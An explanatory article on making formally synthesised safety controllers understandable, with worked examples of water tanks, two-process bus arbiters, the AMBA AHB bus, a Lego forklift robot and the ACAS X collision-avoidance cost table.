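# Interpretability of formally synthesised safety controllers

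## What a synthesised safety controller is, and what it means to understand one

A safety controller is a rule that keeps a system out of unsafe states, such as a tank overflowing or two cars colliding. For each state, it gives the action or actions the system may take next. Much of the literature calls it a policy or a strategy. Engineers usually write controllers by hand and test them afterwards. In controller synthesis, a computer derives the controller from a model, which is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, and a specification, which is a formal statement of what the system must or must never do. The logician Alonzo Church posed this problem in 1962.

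The resulting controller is correct by construction, so nobody has to program or debug it. But in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019) found that hardly anyone outside research used synthesis tools. A common argument against the tools was that their output is mostly unreadable. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026) raise the same complaint in *dtControl 2+ε*, describing controllers in the form of unstructured tables, sometimes with millions of rows, that even domain experts cannot follow and engineers are reluctant to maintain or certify. Work on the interpretability of synthesised controllers tries to make them understandable without losing the guarantee of correctness.

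### From model and specification to controller

A model lists the states of the system, the actions available in each, and the states that can follow each action. Specifications are usually formulas in a temporal logic, which has operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step"). *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and its inflow valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The second requirement, applied to closing the valve, is written G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close), which means that whenever the valve is open now and closed one second later, it stays closed for two more seconds. Both are safety requirements, meaning that any violation shows up after finitely many steps and nothing later can undo it.

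The computation treats control as a game against the surroundings and works backwards from the unsafe states. It starts with the set X₀ of all states that are not themselves unsafe, and then shrinks the set round by round:

Xᵢ₊₁ = the states s in Xᵢ that have some action a for which every possible successor of s lies in Xᵢ.

The computation stops when a round removes no states. The remaining states form the winning region. In each of them, the controller allows exactly the actions that cannot lead out of the region. A controller that may allow several actions in one state is called permissive, and this one is maximally permissive, meaning that no safe controller allows more. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) cites the classical result that the maximally permissive controller, if one exists, is unique, needs no memory, and can be computed in time proportional to the number of states times the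 number of actions.

Because synthesis works backwards, the controller avoids actions that could cause a violation later. In the hot-water tank example, it does not open the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres, although the tank holds 100. This is because the valve, once open, must stay open for three seconds, while the inflow can reach 2 litres a second and there may be no outflow.

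### A tank small enough to solve by hand

A much smaller example tank has levels 0 to 5. Level 0 and levels of 5 or more are unsafe. In each step, the pump adds 0 or 2 units, and then 0 or 1 unit drains away. The controller's pump setting can't depend on how much will drain in that step, and only the level at the end of the step has to be safe.

| Level | Pump on leads to | Pump off leads to | Allowed |
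|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 or 2 | 1 or 0 | on |
| 2 | 4 or 3 | 2 or 1 | on, off |
| 3 | 5 or 4 | 3 or 2 | off |
| 4 | 6 or 5 | 4 or 3 | off |

Every level from 1 to 4 has at least one action whose outcomes all stay between 1 and 4, so the first round removes nothing and the winning region is complete.

If the pump adds 4 units instead of 2, no controller can keep the tank safe, so the specification is unrealisable for that model. At level 1, switching the pump on can now lead to level 5 and leaving it off can lead to level 0, so level 1 drops out. Leaving the pump off at level 2 is then no longer safe, because it may lead to level 1, so level 2 drops out in the next round. Levels 3 and 4 then drop out in turn.

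For the original tank, the first and last columns of the table are the controller in its plainest form, a lookup table. The same controller fits into a decision tree, which is a tree of tests on the state whose leaves give the allowed actions:

```
level ≤ 1?
├─ yes: on
└─ no:  level ≤ 2?
        ├─ yes: on or off
        └─ no:  off
```

This tree has five nodes, two tests and three leaves. A smaller one would not do, because the controller has three different sets of allowed actions and each needs a leaf of its own. Now commit to "off" at level 2. Choosing one allowed action per state is called determinisation, and it brings the tree down to three nodes:

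```
level ≤ 1?
├─ yes: on
└─ no:  off
```

The tank is as safe as before, since the smaller tree uses only actions that the larger one allowed. This holds for every safety controller but not for every kind of goal (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021, *dtControl 2.0*). If the goal is to reach a place eventually, a careless choice among the allowed actions can leave the system stuck in a loop.

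The saving grows with the number of actions. A leaf of a permissive tree may carry any non-empty set of actions, and m actions give 2ᵐ − 1 such sets, which is 3 for the tank and 1,023 for a system with ten actions. Two states that share nine allowed actions and differ in the tenth need separate leaves in the permissive tree, but one leaf can serve both after determinisation. However, the three-node tree no longer records that the pump may run at level 2, so a reader could easily conclude that running it there is dangerous. An owner also has less freedom to pump when electricity is cheap.

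### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds only if the tank behaves as the model allows. If a leak lets 2 units drain in one step, the three-node tree still leaves the pump off at level 2, and the tank may run dry. The synthesis made no mistake, since the model included no such leak. Alshiekh and colleagues build this condition into the game by counting a play as won by the controller if the surroundings behave in a way the model rules out.

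Correctness also depends on the specification. If determinisation had instead turned the pump on at level 2, and one unit drained in every step, the level would alternate between 2 and 3, and the pump would switch on or off at every step until it wore out. The small tank's specification allows this. Alshiekh and colleagues included their three-second rule to limit wear on the valve. Kress-Gazit and Torfah argue that because correctness is only relative to the specification, developers need to understand what the synthesised system does in order to write good specifications.

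### Adding probabilities

The tank's model records what can happen but not how likely it is. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds that information: each action, taken in a given state, leads to the possible next states with given probabilities. Instead of asking whether an action can end badly, the computation then asks how probable a bad end is. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of a state over the next h steps as the lowest probability of a violation that any controller can achieve from there. The risk of an action averages over the states that may follow:

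risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · risk(s′, h − 1), summed over all next states s′.

The risk of a state is the risk of its safest action. An unsafe state has risk 1, and a safe state with no steps left has risk 0. These values determine the risks with one step left, which in turn determine the risks with two steps left, and so on.

Suppose a unit drains from the small tank with probability 0.95. Running the pump at level 3 then leads to the unsafe level 5 with probability 0.05 and otherwise to level 4, from which the tank can stay safe, so the risk of the action is 0.05. A shield is a synthesised component that lets another agent act freely but blocks any action whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. It would permit running the pump at a threshold of 0.1 and block it at 0.01. The reliability of both decisions depends on the accuracy of the 0.95 figure.

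### Tables, bits and trees

The tank's table has four rows because its state is a single number. With n variables that take k values each, a table needs kⁿ rows, so three variables with ten values each give a thousand rows, and six give a million. Requirements about time also add states, because the controller must track how long a setting has lasted. The hot-water tank has only one valve and four short clauses in its specification, but the game Alshiekh and colleagues derived for it has 602 states.

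Large controllers are often compressed into a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph of yes/no tests on the individual bits of a state. In binary, the tank's levels 1 to 4 are 001, 010, 011 and 100. A BDD for the permissive controller tests the left bit first, and if it is 1, the pump stays off. If it is 0, the BDD tests the middle bit, and the pump is on if that bit is 0. If the middle bit is 1, the right bit decides between "on or off" (0) and "off" (1). Both routes to "off" end in the same node, and this sharing makes the graph smaller. Sharing saves no space with only four levels, but it saves a great deal on large tables. For a helicopter model with 280,539 states, Ashok and colleagues obtained a determinised BDD of 870 nodes, the smallest from 20 attempts with different starting orders of the bits.

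The test "is the middle bit 1?" does not refer directly to the water level. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method, called bit-blasting, which numbers all the states in some order and writes the numbers in binary. A single bit need not correspond to any physical quantity. A decision tree can test "level ≤ 2" directly, and it can test different variables in different branches, while an ordered BDD must keep to one order throughout. For the helicopter, Ashok and colleagues' determinised tree had 123 nodes. But if every state requires a different action, a tree has a leaf for each state and roughly twice as many nodes as the table has rows.

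Synthesis can produce a readable controller. *GenSys* (Samuel, D'Souza and Komondoor, 2021) solves a game in which Cinderella empties two adjacent buckets out of five in a circle, and her stepmother then spreads one unit of water over the five however she likes. Cinderella loses if a bucket overflows. Water comes in any amount, so the game has infinitely many states. Yet for buckets of three units, the synthesised controller is a table of five rows. In one row, Cinderella empties buckets 1 and 2 if the other three hold at most 2 units each and buckets 3 and 5 together hold at most 3. Each of the other rows moves the same rule one place further round the circle. The rows describe regions of states by formulas, and the problem is regular enough for five formulas to suffice. Large controllers for real machines often have less regularity, or have regularity that no tool has yet found.

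### What there is to understand, and for whom

Understanding a controller can mean understanding any of three things. The first is the whole controller, or what it does across all states. The second is a single decision, such as why the pump may not run at level 3. It may not run because adding 2 would bring the level to 5 if nothing drains. This short explanation comes from the model, since the row in the table only records "off". The third is the specification and the model behind the controller, including whether the tank really overflows at 5 and whether 2 units can ever drain at once. Knowing the whole three-node tree is not enough to answer those questions.

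Designers need to understand the whole controller, mainly so that they can check the specification and the model behind it. Odd behaviour in a controller that is correct by construction points to an error in one of these, so Kinská and colleagues count explanation as part of validating the model. Certifiers need an argument that covers every state and grounds for believing that the model fits the real machine. Chakraborty and colleagues mention the engineer who must supply such arguments and then maintain and adapt the system. An operator mostly wants a quick explanation of one decision. In Rieder and colleagues' example, an operator asks why a vehicle at position 3, with an object at position 7, may not keep its speed.

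The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes a similar distinction in its guidance on machine learning. It separates explainability for development and for analysis after operation from operational explainability, which it places under human factors. That guidance covers only machine learning, but a proposed new issue, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. A controller computed from logical formulas would presumably count as symbolic AI.

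*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that "interpretable" refers to several distinct ideas. The paper is about models learned from data, but its distinctions also apply to synthesised controllers. A model is simulatable if a person can step through all of its calculations in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part has an intuitive explanation of its own. Algorithmic transparency concerns the procedure that produced the model, for instance whether it provably arrives at a unique solution. Synthesised safety controllers have a high degree of algorithmic transparency, given the classical result above, whereas deep neural networks, by Lipton's account, lack it. However, a large lookup table is not simulatable as a whole, and BDDs are hard to decompose into intuitive parts because their parts are bits.

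Lipton also observed that the total size of a decision tree can grow much faster than the path from root to leaf. A balanced tree of 1,023 nodes needs only nine tests for any one decision. That may well be enough for the operator, but the designer still has to understand all 1,023 nodes. For this reason Lipton denied that decision trees are interpretable by nature, and suggested that a deep one could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Work on controllers usually measures comprehensibility by counting nodes, but Kinská and colleagues concede that it also depends on how complicated the tests are. A representation of a controller is therefore interpretable for a particular reader and purpose if that reader can work out from it what they need to know about the controller, in reasonable time and in terms of quantities that mean something to them.

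An explanation can meet that standard and still be wrong. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the controller does in every state it covers. In machine learning some disagreement is normal, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, keeps decision trees simulatable by limiting their depth. Ashok and colleagues' tool instead reproduces the controller exactly, or a safe part of it after determinisation, and does not generalise from examples. The tank example shows why they are strict. A tree with a single leaf, "off", would be very simple and would give an allowed action at three of the four levels, but following it at level 1 could run the tank dry.

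## A bus arbiter that is correct but not what its designer meant

An arbiter is a controller that decides which of several components may use a shared resource, such as the wiring between parts of a chip. Kress-Gazit and Torfah use a very small arbiter to show how a controller can meet its specification and still surprise the person who wrote the specification. Two processes share the resource. Process 1 requests it with the signal r₁ and may use it when the arbiter raises the signal g₁. Process 2 has the corresponding signals r₂ and g₂. The arbiter controls only the grants, while the requests come from its surroundings, which the literature calls the environment.

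The specification has three formulas, in which F means "now or at some later step":

| Formula | In words |
|---|---|
| G(¬g₁ ∨ ¬g₂) | The arbiter never grants the resource to both processes at once. |
| G(r₁ → F g₁) | Every request from process 1 eventually gets a grant. |
| G(r₂ → F g₂) | Every request from process 2 eventually gets a grant. |

The ban on double grants is a safety requirement, like the rules for the water tank. The formulas about requests are liveness requirements. No finite stretch of behaviour can violate them, because a process may still get its grant however long it has waited.

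### Two arbiters for one specification

A synthesis tool might return a request-driven arbiter, which grants the resource when a process asks for it and serves process 1 first if both ask at once. It might equally return an alternating arbiter, which grants the resource to process 1, then process 2, then process 1 again, forever, whatever the requests are. Over six steps the two could behave like this:

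| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | none | r₁, r₂ | none | none | r₂ | none |
| Request-driven arbiter | none | none | g₁ | g₂ | none | g₂ |
| Alternating arbiter | g₁ | g₂ | g₁ | g₂ | g₁ | g₂ |

Both arbiters satisfy all three formulas, but in steps 1 and 5 the alternating arbiter gives the resource to process 1, which has no request outstanding. None of the formulas requires a grant to answer a request, although, as Kress-Gazit and Torfah point out, any human reader would assume that grants are meant to do so. The specification is underspecified, meaning it allows behaviour its author did not want.

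The request-driven arbiter also breaks ties in favour of process 1, although no formula in the specification requires this. The tool had to break the tie somehow, and another tool might have broken it the other way. In the finished state graph, the transition that puts process 1 first looks exactly like the transitions that the specification forced. The graph has only a handful of states, but it is still opaque because it doesn't record which choices came from the designer and which from the tool.

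The designer can recover part of that record afterwards through coverage analysis, by flipping one output in one state and checking whether the controller still meets the specification. If it does, the tool chose that output freely. For example, g₁ is off in the first state of the request-driven arbiter, but turning it on would not violate the specification. A skeleton shows the same kind of information in a state graph, with a question mark wherever the specification leaves an output open. Kress-Gazit and Torfah's skeleton for the request-driven arbiter has question marks at the first state and at the decision to put process 1 first.

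However, coverage can miss unwanted behaviour. Nobody wanted the alternating arbiter, yet every one of its outputs passes the test, because switching a grant off would leave one process unserved forever and switching on a second grant would break the ban on double grants. A vacuity check works better here because it looks for a stronger formula that the controller also satisfies. The alternating arbiter satisfies G F g₁ ("process 1 gets the resource again and again"), which does not mention requests.

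The obvious repair is to replace "if" with "if and only if", and Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest G(r₁ ↔ F g₁). This formula is too strong. If process 1 makes no request at step 1, the formula forbids any grant to it from then on, and if it makes a request at step 2, the formula demands one. No arbiter can satisfy both demands. A version that works comes from Baumeister, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020), in *Explainable Reactive Synthesis*:

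(r₁ R ¬g₁) ∧ G(g₁ → r₁ ∨ X(r₁ R ¬g₁))

Here r₁ R ¬g₁ means that g₁ stays off up to and including the step in which r₁ comes on. So process 1 gets no grant before its first request, and after a grant it gets no other until it requests again, unless it is already requesting when the grant is given. This formula is correct, but much harder to read than the incorrect one.

### A specification that no arbiter can meet

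The failed repair is an example of the opposite mistake, demanding too much. This mistake is easier to notice, because the tool returns no controller. Finding the cause can still be hard. To illustrate this, Kress-Gazit and Torfah set the ban on double grants aside and add a signal a, also controlled by the environment, which indicates whether the resource is accessible:

- φ₁ = G(r₁ → F g₁)
- φ₂ = G(r₂ → F g₂)
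- φ₃ = G(¬a → ¬g₁ ∧ ¬g₂), or "no grants while access is off"

The environment can defeat every arbiter by sending r₁ once and keeping a off forever. The arbiter must then eventually grant to process 1 but is never allowed to. The formulas are still satisfiable, since an arbiter that always grants to process 1 satisfies all of them when r₁ and a are always on. They are unrealisable because no arbiter can satisfy them in every environment.

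In this example a single fixed sequence of inputs explains the failure, but that is not always possible. Suppose a system must turn on its output exactly when the environment turns on an input, and the system has to move first. For any input sequence fixed in advance, some output sequence matches it. The environment wins only by watching each output and then doing the opposite. The explanation is then a counterstrategy, a controller for the environment, which can be as large and unreadable as an ordinary controller.

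Another way to explain the failure is to reduce the specification to a minimal unrealisable core. This is a set of formulas that no controller can satisfy together, although some controller could satisfy the rest if any one were left out. The arbiter's specification has two such cores, {φ₁, φ₃} and {φ₂, φ₃}. Without φ₃, the arbiter can grant what the processes ask for, and without φ₁, an arbiter that never grants anything satisfies the rest of the first core. A designer who repairs only φ₁ still has an unrealisable specification because the second core remains.

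Cores are more useful when the specification is longer. Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Unsynthesizable Cores*, describe a robot that must travel along a corridor to a goal, stay out of one room while it senses a person, and keep its camera on. If the robot always senses a person, it can't take the only route to the goal. An earlier analysis tool highlighted all the safety requirements as possible causes of the failure, including the one about the camera, which a minimal core leaves out.

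Kress-Gazit and Torfah give two ways to repair the arbiter. One is to weaken the guarantee for each process. For process 1 it becomes G(r₁ → ((¬a ∨ g₂) W g₁)), where W is "weak until". This means that at every step after a request, until the grant comes, either access is off or process 2 has the resource. The weakened specification is realisable, but it is underspecified because it doesn't require the grant ever to come. An arbiter that gives process 2 the resource whenever access is on satisfies the new formulas, even though process 1 waits forever.

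The alternative is to assume that the environment satisfies G F a, meaning that access is available infinitely often. The original guarantees then hold, but only as long as the real resource satisfies this assumption.

Both repairs also depend on who moves first. In Kress-Gazit and Torfah's setting, the arbiter chooses its outputs before the environment responds. The environment can then still win by sending r₁ at once, turning access off the first time the arbiter grants anything, and leaving it on at all other steps. Either repair works only if the arbiter can read a before it decides on a grant, a condition that does not appear in the formulas.

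### The AMBA bus

One real bus that needs such an arbiter is AHB, the high-performance bus in AMBA, ARM's standard for communication between the parts of a chip. AHB serves up to 16 "masters", the components that start transfers, and the arbiter decides which master may use the bus. Godhal, Chatterjee and Henzinger (2010), in *Synthesis of AMBA AHB from Formal Specification*, started from an earlier specification by other researchers. Synthesising an arbiter for ten masters from that earlier specification took about five hours and produced a circuit of 45,912 logic gates. Synthesis failed for more than ten masters.

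Godhal and colleagues then rewrote the specification and used the same tool. The arbiter for ten masters shrank to 2,825 gates and took less than eleven minutes to synthesise, so most of the original 45,912 gates were not needed to share a bus among ten masters. An arbiter for 16 masters took about an hour and had 6,056 gates. The new specification was longer, with 9 assumptions and 12 guarantees instead of 4 and 11. Even with the better specification, the sizes were erratic, with 5,178 gates for 12 masters but only 3,712 for 13.

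Such results are less surprising given how the tool builds circuits. It first computes a BDD of all the outputs that the specification allows, usually several for each input. It then goes through the output signals one at a time and fixes each as a function of the inputs, simplifying the function where the specification allows. This form of determinisation optimises only for a compact formula. A person designing an arbiter would start from an idea such as taking turns, but the synthesised gates need not reflect any such idea.

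Later work tried to limit the growth in size. *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016) traced an exponential blow-up in earlier AMBA results to the order of the variables in the BDDs, and avoided it by reordering them during the construction. *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study* (2014) treated the arbiter as a ring of components that pass a token around, so the total size grows only in proportion to the number of components. A design that repeats one small component should also be easier to understand, although the reported gains are in memory and synthesis time.

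A gate count doesn't show whether an engineer could follow the circuit. Kress-Gazit and Torfah give a more direct impression by printing programs side by side. A hand-written arbiter for two clients is a loop with two if-statements, each of which grants the resource to one client if that client is asking for it. A third client adds a third if-statement. The synthesis tool Acacia+ produced programs with 4 numbered states for two clients and 15 for three, each state with its own list of conditions for moving to other states. The three-client program also grants the resource to client 2 before checking any requests.

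### The Lego forklift

Most AMBA studies aimed to make synthesis faster or circuits smaller. In *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) wanted to know what a software engineer would struggle with. GR(1) is a fragment of temporal logic for which synthesis is comparatively fast. Their robot had to carry cargo between stations, avoid obstacles and stop when somebody pressed the emergency button. They developed two variants of the controller, one that paused for two seconds after each action and one that ran continuously. Each took about two seconds to synthesise, and the controllers had 3,412 and 2,888 states.

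An early version of the forklift sometimes stopped at a station and never moved again. The specification assumed that the station sensor's reading does not change while the robot stands still, and that the robot eventually leaves the station if it drives forward. Both assumptions are reasonable, but as in the game for the hot-water tank, the controller also wins if the environment breaks one. The forklift drove forward for one step, was still at the station, and stopped. Because it then never left the station, the second assumption was false, and the controller satisfied the specification without having to deliver anything.

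Maoz and Ringert found this out by having the tool label every transition as fulfilling a goal, working towards one, or preventing the environment from fulfilling an assumption. The labels provided the kind of record of purpose that the two-process arbiter lacks, and their controller, with 80 states, was small enough to search. Towards the end of the project, the controllers were too large to inspect by hand.

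Unrealisable specifications caused similar trouble. When Maoz and Ringert added a signal to confirm that the fork had finished moving, synthesis failed, and the counterstrategy had 3,735 states. Their tool generated a program for exploring it, but the program was too big to compile. They stepped through a text printout by hand until they found that the environment could confirm the same lift twice in a row, so that the forklift counted as loaded and then immediately as empty. They fixed this by adding the assumption that one confirmation never directly follows another. They concluded that understanding synthesised behaviour and why a specification is unrealisable become major challenges as specifications grow. This was one project, carried out by experts in the method, but less experienced engineers are unlikely to have found it easier.

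In the continuous variant, an assumption also failed by accident. The specification assumed at most two low obstacles between stations. A distance sensor that flickered around its threshold reported more than two, and the forklift then drove on without stopping for any obstacles.

### Asking for fewer states and fewer cycles

Synthesis tools can return any correct controller, however convoluted, so one response is to ask for a simple one. Bounded synthesis does this by limiting the number of states. The tool uses a solver for true/false constraints to look for a controller with one state, then two, and so on, so the first one it finds has the fewest states possible.

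Finkbeiner and Klein (2016), in *Bounded Cycle Synthesis*, argue that the number of states is not enough. They also limit the number of cycles, meaning the different ways in which the controller can leave a state and return to it without passing through any other state twice. Programs that people write have few loops, and this is part of what makes them readable. A state graph can have an enormous number. Finkbeiner and Klein split the AMBA arbiter into modules and compared three methods:

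| Module | Acacia+ | Bounded states | Bounded states and cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration, two masters | 26 states, 5,439,901 cycles | 2 states, 3 cycles | 2 states, 3 cycles |
| Arbitration, three masters | 111 states, over 9,999,999 cycles | 3 states, 8 cycles | 3 states, 4 cycles |
| TBURST4 (bursts of four transfers) | 14 states, 61 cycles | 7 states, 19 cycles | 7 states, 7 cycles |

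Most of the improvement came from bounding the number of states. Limiting cycles as well gave a further improvement on 7 of the 14 modules. This usually added little time, but for TBURST4 it raised the time from 8 seconds to 207. Acacia+ took less than a second on TBURST4, and Finkbeiner and Klein acknowledge that it can handle larger specifications than their tool.

Minimising a controller's states can also conflict with minimising its cycles. Finkbeiner and Klein construct a specification in which the controller must repeat each input bit one step later for k steps and must then give the same output as at the start. The smallest controller has 2k + 1 states. It saves one state by returning to where it began, so each of the 2ᵏ possible input sequences becomes a separate cycle. A controller with one more state to finish in has only one cycle. For k = 10, adding a 22nd state reduces the number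 of cycles from 1,024 to one.

A small controller isn't necessarily the intended one either. In Baumeister and colleagues' version of the two-process arbiter, outputs depend only on the current state. The smallest solution to the original three formulas has two states, and since each process needs a state that grants to it, any two-state arbiter grants the resource at every step. An arbiter without unrequested grants needs four states. Minimising the number of states therefore produces an arbiter that the designer did not want. But a designer who sees only two states, both of which grant the resource, will probably spot the gap in the specification at once, which would be much less likely with a graph of 26 states.

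### Building the controller one requirement at a time

Baumeister and colleagues explain how the final controller came about, without changing it. Their tool first synthesises a controller for a small part of the specification. The designer then adds a requirement, and the tool repairs the controller with as few changes as possible. A change either gives a state a different output or redirects transitions from one state to another. The tool justifies each change, or sometimes a small group of changes, with a counterexample, which is a run that violates the specification and that the change makes impossible.

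Their worked example begins with the alternating arbiter and adds the requirement that there be no unrequested grants:

| Change | Counterexample that justifies it |
|---|---|
| The first state grants nothing. | Nobody asks, yet both processes get the resource in turn. |
| If nobody asks, the arbiter stays in the first state. | Nobody asks, yet process 2 keeps getting the resource. |
| If process 1 asks alone, the arbiter moves to a new state that serves it. | Process 1 keeps asking, and only process 2 gets the resource. |
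| If both ask at once, the arbiter moves to another new state, so that process 1 is served as well. | Both ask at once, and only process 2 gets the resource. |
| If process 1 asks while process 2 has the resource, the arbiter serves process 1 next. | The processes take turns asking, and process 1 never gets the resource. |

The result is a four-state arbiter with a stated reason for every departure from the alternating arbiter. These reasons explain more than a skeleton, which shows where the tool made a choice but not what an alternative would have led to. Baumeister and colleagues prove that every minimal repair has such an explanation, though it may not be unique, since different counterexamples can justify the same change.

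The explanations grow quickly. Extending this arbiter to three clients doubled it to eight states and took 19 changes, each with its own counterexample. The tool took 288 seconds, compared with 26 for the ordinary synthesis tool BoSy. For the AMBA module that encodes which master has the bus, going from four to six masters took 22 changes and 973 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for BoSy. On the modules for arbitration and locking, both tools exceeded the two-hour limit.

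Neither Finkbeiner and Klein nor Baumeister and colleagues tested their methods on readers. Seven cycles are probably easier to follow than 61, but it is much less clear whether working through 22 counterexamples helps someone understand a six-state module better than studying its states would.

### Does synthesis owe anyone a readable controller?

Readability matters even when a synthesised controller is correct, because the specification can leave some behaviour open. The arbiter's three formulas did not specify who goes first or whether grants need requests. If nobody reads the controller, nobody may notice how the tool resolved these questions until the system is running. Hardly anyone reads the machine code that a compiler produces, but a compiler starts from a program that already determines what the system will do.

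Finkbeiner and Klein add that many people find a program easier to understand precisely than a temporal formula, a claim others have since tested in experiments. They ask whether a program synthesised from a poorly understood specification deserves more trust than a hand-written program that its author understands well. They propose dividing a system into modules small enough for a programmer to inspect, and synthesising each one in its simplest form.

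The forklift project only partly supports this reply. Maoz and Ringert initially assumed that turning the robot always clears its distance sensor. They inspected the synthesised controller and were satisfied with it, but the robot then drove into a corner, turned to face the other wall, and stopped. Reading the controller had revealed nothing wrong because it was consistent with their mistaken assumption about the room. In the case of the forklift that stood still at the station, they discovered the fault by running the robot, then used the labelled transitions to find the cause. A readable controller seems most useful after someone has noticed odd behaviour, and it cannot replace testing the system in its real surroundings.

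## ACAS X: an aircraft safety system whose logic is a table of numbers

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) led its development as a successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large passenger aircraft worldwide must carry. TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand, whereas ACAS X looks up its advice in a table of costs that a computer calculated from a Markov decision process (MDP). Nobody can read the table's millions of entries from end to end, yet aviation authorities accepted it, relying mostly on testing.

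### How TCAS decides

Two mid-air collisions over California, in 1978 and 1986, led the United States to require an onboard warning system, TCAS, that works independently of air traffic control. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the core of its logic. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines and alerts if the time to closest approach and the expected miss distance are both small. It then calculates where a standard climb and a standard descent would take the aircraft, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. Finally, it picks the gentlest advisory in that direction that achieves the required separation. In one example, the requirement is 400 feet and the better direction is down. Stopping the climb would not give enough separation, but descending at 1,500 feet per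 minute would, so TCAS advises that rate rather than 2,500.

An engineer can follow this reasoning for a single encounter. The full specification is much harder because it adds many rules for noisy sensors, slow pilots, several intruders at once, and changes to earlier advice. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) includes a fragment that sets a flag called ZHIT when two quantities are both below a threshold called G.ZTHR. Anyone who knows the abbreviations can read this rule, but it gives no reason for the threshold. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) reports that the justification for some of the heuristic rules has been lost.

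Reading the rules one by one also doesn't show what changing one would do. Katz and colleagues write that any change can have far-reaching, hard-to-predict effects on collision risk and the number of alerts. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that version 7.1 of TCAS contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate.

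The rules also made assumptions about pilots that were not always true. In 2002, two aircraft approached each other over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS advised one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew descended because the air traffic controller had told them to. TCAS did not reverse its advice to the second crew, and the aircraft collided. Developers later modified TCAS for this situation. Kochenderfer and colleagues argue that making the logic robust in general required a different design.

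### From penalties to a table

The designers of ACAS X write a model and a list of penalties instead of rules about when to alert, and a computer works out the best advice for every state. For vertical advice, a state has five variables: the altitude difference, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose their horizontal separation. The last variable represents the whole horizontal geometry, which keeps the table small enough to compute. The possible actions are to give no advisory or to give one such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". In the model, the intruder accelerates at random and the pilot takes a random time to respond.

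The largest penalty is for a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Alerting, strengthening an advisory and reversing one carry smaller penalties, without which the system would alert far too often. Castle, one of the developers, told the Flight Safety Foundation that the team could have designed a perfectly safe system that alerted pilots all the time.

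The computation, known as dynamic programming, assigns a cost to each action in each state:

cost(s, a) = penalty(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) · (lowest cost of any action in s′), summed over all next states s′.

This calculation resembles the formula for risk in an MDP, but also counts the penalties for alerting. It starts at the moment of the potential collision, when the costs are known, and works backwards one step at a time.

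In a made-up example, altitude comes in whole levels, and two aircraft collide if they are at the same level when no steps are left. Without an alert, the altitude difference stays the same with probability 0.5 and moves one level up or down with probability 0.25 each. After the advisory "climb", the pilot's own aircraft gains one level with probability 0.8, two levels with probability 0.1, and none with probability 0.1. After "descend", it loses levels with the same probabilities. The penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 50 for each step with an alert.

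| Steps left | Own aircraft | Cost of no alert | Cost of "climb" | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | same level as intruder | 500 | 150 | climb or descend |
| 1 | one level above | 250 | 50 | climb |
| 1 | two levels above | 0 | 50 | no alert |
| 2 | same level as intruder | 100 | 105 | no alert |
| 2 | one level above | 62.5 | 55 | climb |

The last two rows use the results of the first three. For example, with two steps left and both aircraft at the same level, the total for "climb" is 50 for the alert, plus 0.8 · 50 + 0.1 · 150 + 0.1 · 0 for the possible next states.

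In the first row, climbing and descending have the same cost. Kochenderfer and colleagues have such a tie in their illustration and break it in favour of descending. Unlike the bus arbiter's state graph, a cost table shows that such a choice was arbitrary, because it stores a cost for every action and so makes ties visible.

Computing the real table took about ten minutes on a single processor thread in 2012, and the table occupied about 300 megabytes. In flight, ACAS X uses the table once a second. Because its sensors are imprecise, it assigns weights to a set of possible states and uses them to average the costs. Suppose that in the example two steps are left, and the pilot's own aircraft is equally likely to be level with the other aircraft or one level above it. The average cost is then 81.25 for no alert and 80 for "climb", so the system advises the pilot to climb. This averaging is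 an approximation, because the costs in the table were computed on the assumption that the exact state will be known later.

During the flight, the system also adds penalties that are not in the table. For example, they discourage descending close to the ground and prevent two equipped aircraft from both climbing. So even someone who knew the whole table could not always predict the system's advice.

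The table is optimal for its model, to the accuracy of its grid, but this does not prove that it is safe in practice. Optimality is also a weaker guarantee than the water tank's winning region, because ACAS X weighs the chance of a collision against the nuisance of an alert. Different penalties for collisions and alerts would produce a different table that was optimal for those penalties.

### How engineers read the table

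Engineers inspect the table by plotting policy slices. They fix all but two of the variables and colour each point of the remaining plane by its best action. A typical slice has the time until a potential collision on one axis and the altitude difference on the other, with the vertical speeds and previous advisory held fixed.

Such plots can show behaviour that looks like a fault. Katz and colleagues present slices of a simplified policy whose only actions are climb, descend and no advisory. In two regions the best action is no advisory, although the aircraft are on or near a collision course. One region lies just before the collision, when neither climbing nor descending can prevent it, so an alert would add a penalty and achieve nothing. In the plots by Kochenderfer and colleagues, this region covers the last five seconds.

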